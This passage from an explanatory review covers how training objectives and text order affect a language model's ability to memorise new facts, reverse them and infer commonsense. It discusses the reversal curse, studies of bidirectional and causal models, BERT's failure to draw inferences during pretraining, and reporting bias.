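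The method is fragile in a real language model. Plain statements such as "the name of Alice is Alice" did not help, so Ma and colleagues had to use statements that mentioned the husband. Accuracy was almost 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

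Still, the result shows that reversal is possible under the autoregressive objective. It also conflicts less with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding than it first appears to, because "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes the source, Alice, a prediction target after a phrase that refers to Bob without naming him.

### New facts from Wikipedia

Invented facts are short and uniform, so experiments with real facts are a useful check. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, collected 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did You Know" column that were mostly too recent or obscure for existing models to have learned. On these facts, they continued pretraining causal models, which read from left to right, and bidirectional models based on T5. The causal models had 23% lower accuracy on questions that directly tested the new facts, although some were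 about ten times as large as the bidirectional models.

The objective alone does not explain this gap. Zhang and colleagues also trained causal models to fill in missing stretches of text, with the same hidden tokens and the same amount of training, and the bidirectional models still did better. The researchers attribute the advantage to having access to context on both sides.

The questions may favour bidirectional models too. For example, one fact is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's perspective. The answer to the direct question is the song's title, but the main clue, the woman's perspective, comes after the title in the training sentence. A causal model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so in training it never has to predict the title from that clue. Part of the gap could therefore be a milder form of the reversal curse.

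Better memory for new facts did not mean more knowledge overall. Before the extra training, the larger bidirectional model (770 million parameters) correctly answered 10% of questions about older background knowledge, while the best causal model (8 billion parameters) correctly answered 59%.

### Inference from everyday facts

Common sense requires inferring new facts as well as recalling a sentence in another order. Someone who knows that birds can fly and that robins are birds can infer that robins can fly without having read it. *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (Porada, Sordoni and Cheung, 2021) tested whether BERT makes such inferences as it learns.

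They pretrained BERT base on Wikipedia and books for a million steps and saved 20 versions along the way. Into a single batch of each version's training text, they inserted 20 general statements such as "a bird can fly". After one update of the parameters, they measured how much more likely the model found the inference:

$$\text{change} = \log p(\text{fly} \mid \text{a robin can \_\_\_})_{\text{after}} - \log p(\text{fly} \mid \text{a robin can \_\_\_})_{\text{before}}.$$

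For comparison, they measured the same change for a wrong answer, taken from a related category such as fish. They repeated this for 711 examples, about five times each. If pretraining taught BERT to reason from general statements to particular cases, the right answer should gain more than the wrong one, and its lead should grow over time.

BERT's knowledge of the particular facts improved during pretraining, since the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers widened. Its ability to draw inferences from newly taught facts did not improve. At the end of pretraining, adding "a bird can fly" to the training data raised the score of the right answer about robins no more than that of the wrong one. Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT acquires commonsense from words that occur together rather than by inference.

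After fine-tuning, however, the same model reached 89% accuracy at judging whether a statement about robins is true, given a general statement about birds. Its score on this test rose throughout pretraining. The labelled examples apparently taught it to combine pieces of knowledge that it did not combine during pretraining.

The experiment by Porada and colleagues is limited because a single update provides little training. BERT had also probably already learned that birds can fly, which left little for the inserted sentence to add. The experiment tests only one rule of inference in a small model. Because they did not train an autoregressive model in the same way, the result does not establish whether the masked objective is better or worse than the alternatives for learning this kind of inference.

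### From names to everyday knowledge

The planted facts differ from commonsense in how text expresses them. A training set may mention a celebrity's mother only a few times, nearly always after the celebrity, while everyday facts appear in many wordings. A left-to-right model learns to predict "shattered" from "the glass", but its training text also includes "shattered glass" and "she heard something shatter and found the glass on the floor". In both, the model has to predict "glass" after the word for breaking, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. Berglund and colleagues likewise expect that varied wording in large training sets hides much of the reversal curse.

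Golovneva and colleagues provide the most direct check, because they also tested their pretrained models on commonsense. The models below all have 1.4 billion parameters. The reversed models trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. One baseline trained on the same text in the normal order only, and the other used the same amount of computation as the reversed models to train on 2 trillion different tokens. The first row shows how often a model named the celebrity, given the parent, in at least one of ten attempts.

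| Test | Normal order, same text | Reversed, names often intact | Reversed, random chunks | Normal order, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to celebrity | 3.2 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| HellaSwag | 44.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| PIQA | 71.6 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Social IQa | 41.5 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.2 |
| WinoGrande | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 62.7 |

The heading "names often intact" overstates how often names were kept whole. To save computation, Golovneva and colleagues kept them whole in only 5% of that model's reversed text and reversed the rest word by word. The model was still the best at reversing facts about celebrities, scoring about three times as high as the baseline, but its commonsense average was only 0.1 points higher than that of the baseline trained on the same text. Reversing text in random chunks helped commonsense more, by 1.5 points on average, but both reversed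 models also had twice as many updates as that baseline. Using the same computation to train on new text in the normal order gave a higher average than either. In these models, learning to reverse facts about people came with little or no gain in commonsense.

The objective could matter more for everyday facts that text mentions rarely and in only one order. But much commonsense knowledge appears even less often, because writers tend to leave out what readers already know, a pattern called reporting bias. Porada and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on this bias by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, and warn that models will never acquire most commonsense knowledge if they learn only from surface patterns, because text supports it only implicitly. Changing which tokens are hidden or the order of prediction can't train a model to predict words that are missing from the text.

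Reporting bias can also distort the facts that do appear. Suppose that one ball in a hundred shatters and the other 99 bounce. If writers mention every shattered ball but only one bounce in ten, the text contains one shattered ball for every 9.9 that bounce. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives "shattered" a probability of

$$p(\text{shattered} \mid \text{ball}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9.9} \approx 0.09,$$

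nine times the true rate. The autoregressive, masked and permutation objectives would all lead to the same wrong figure, and so would any amount of further text from writers with the same habits.
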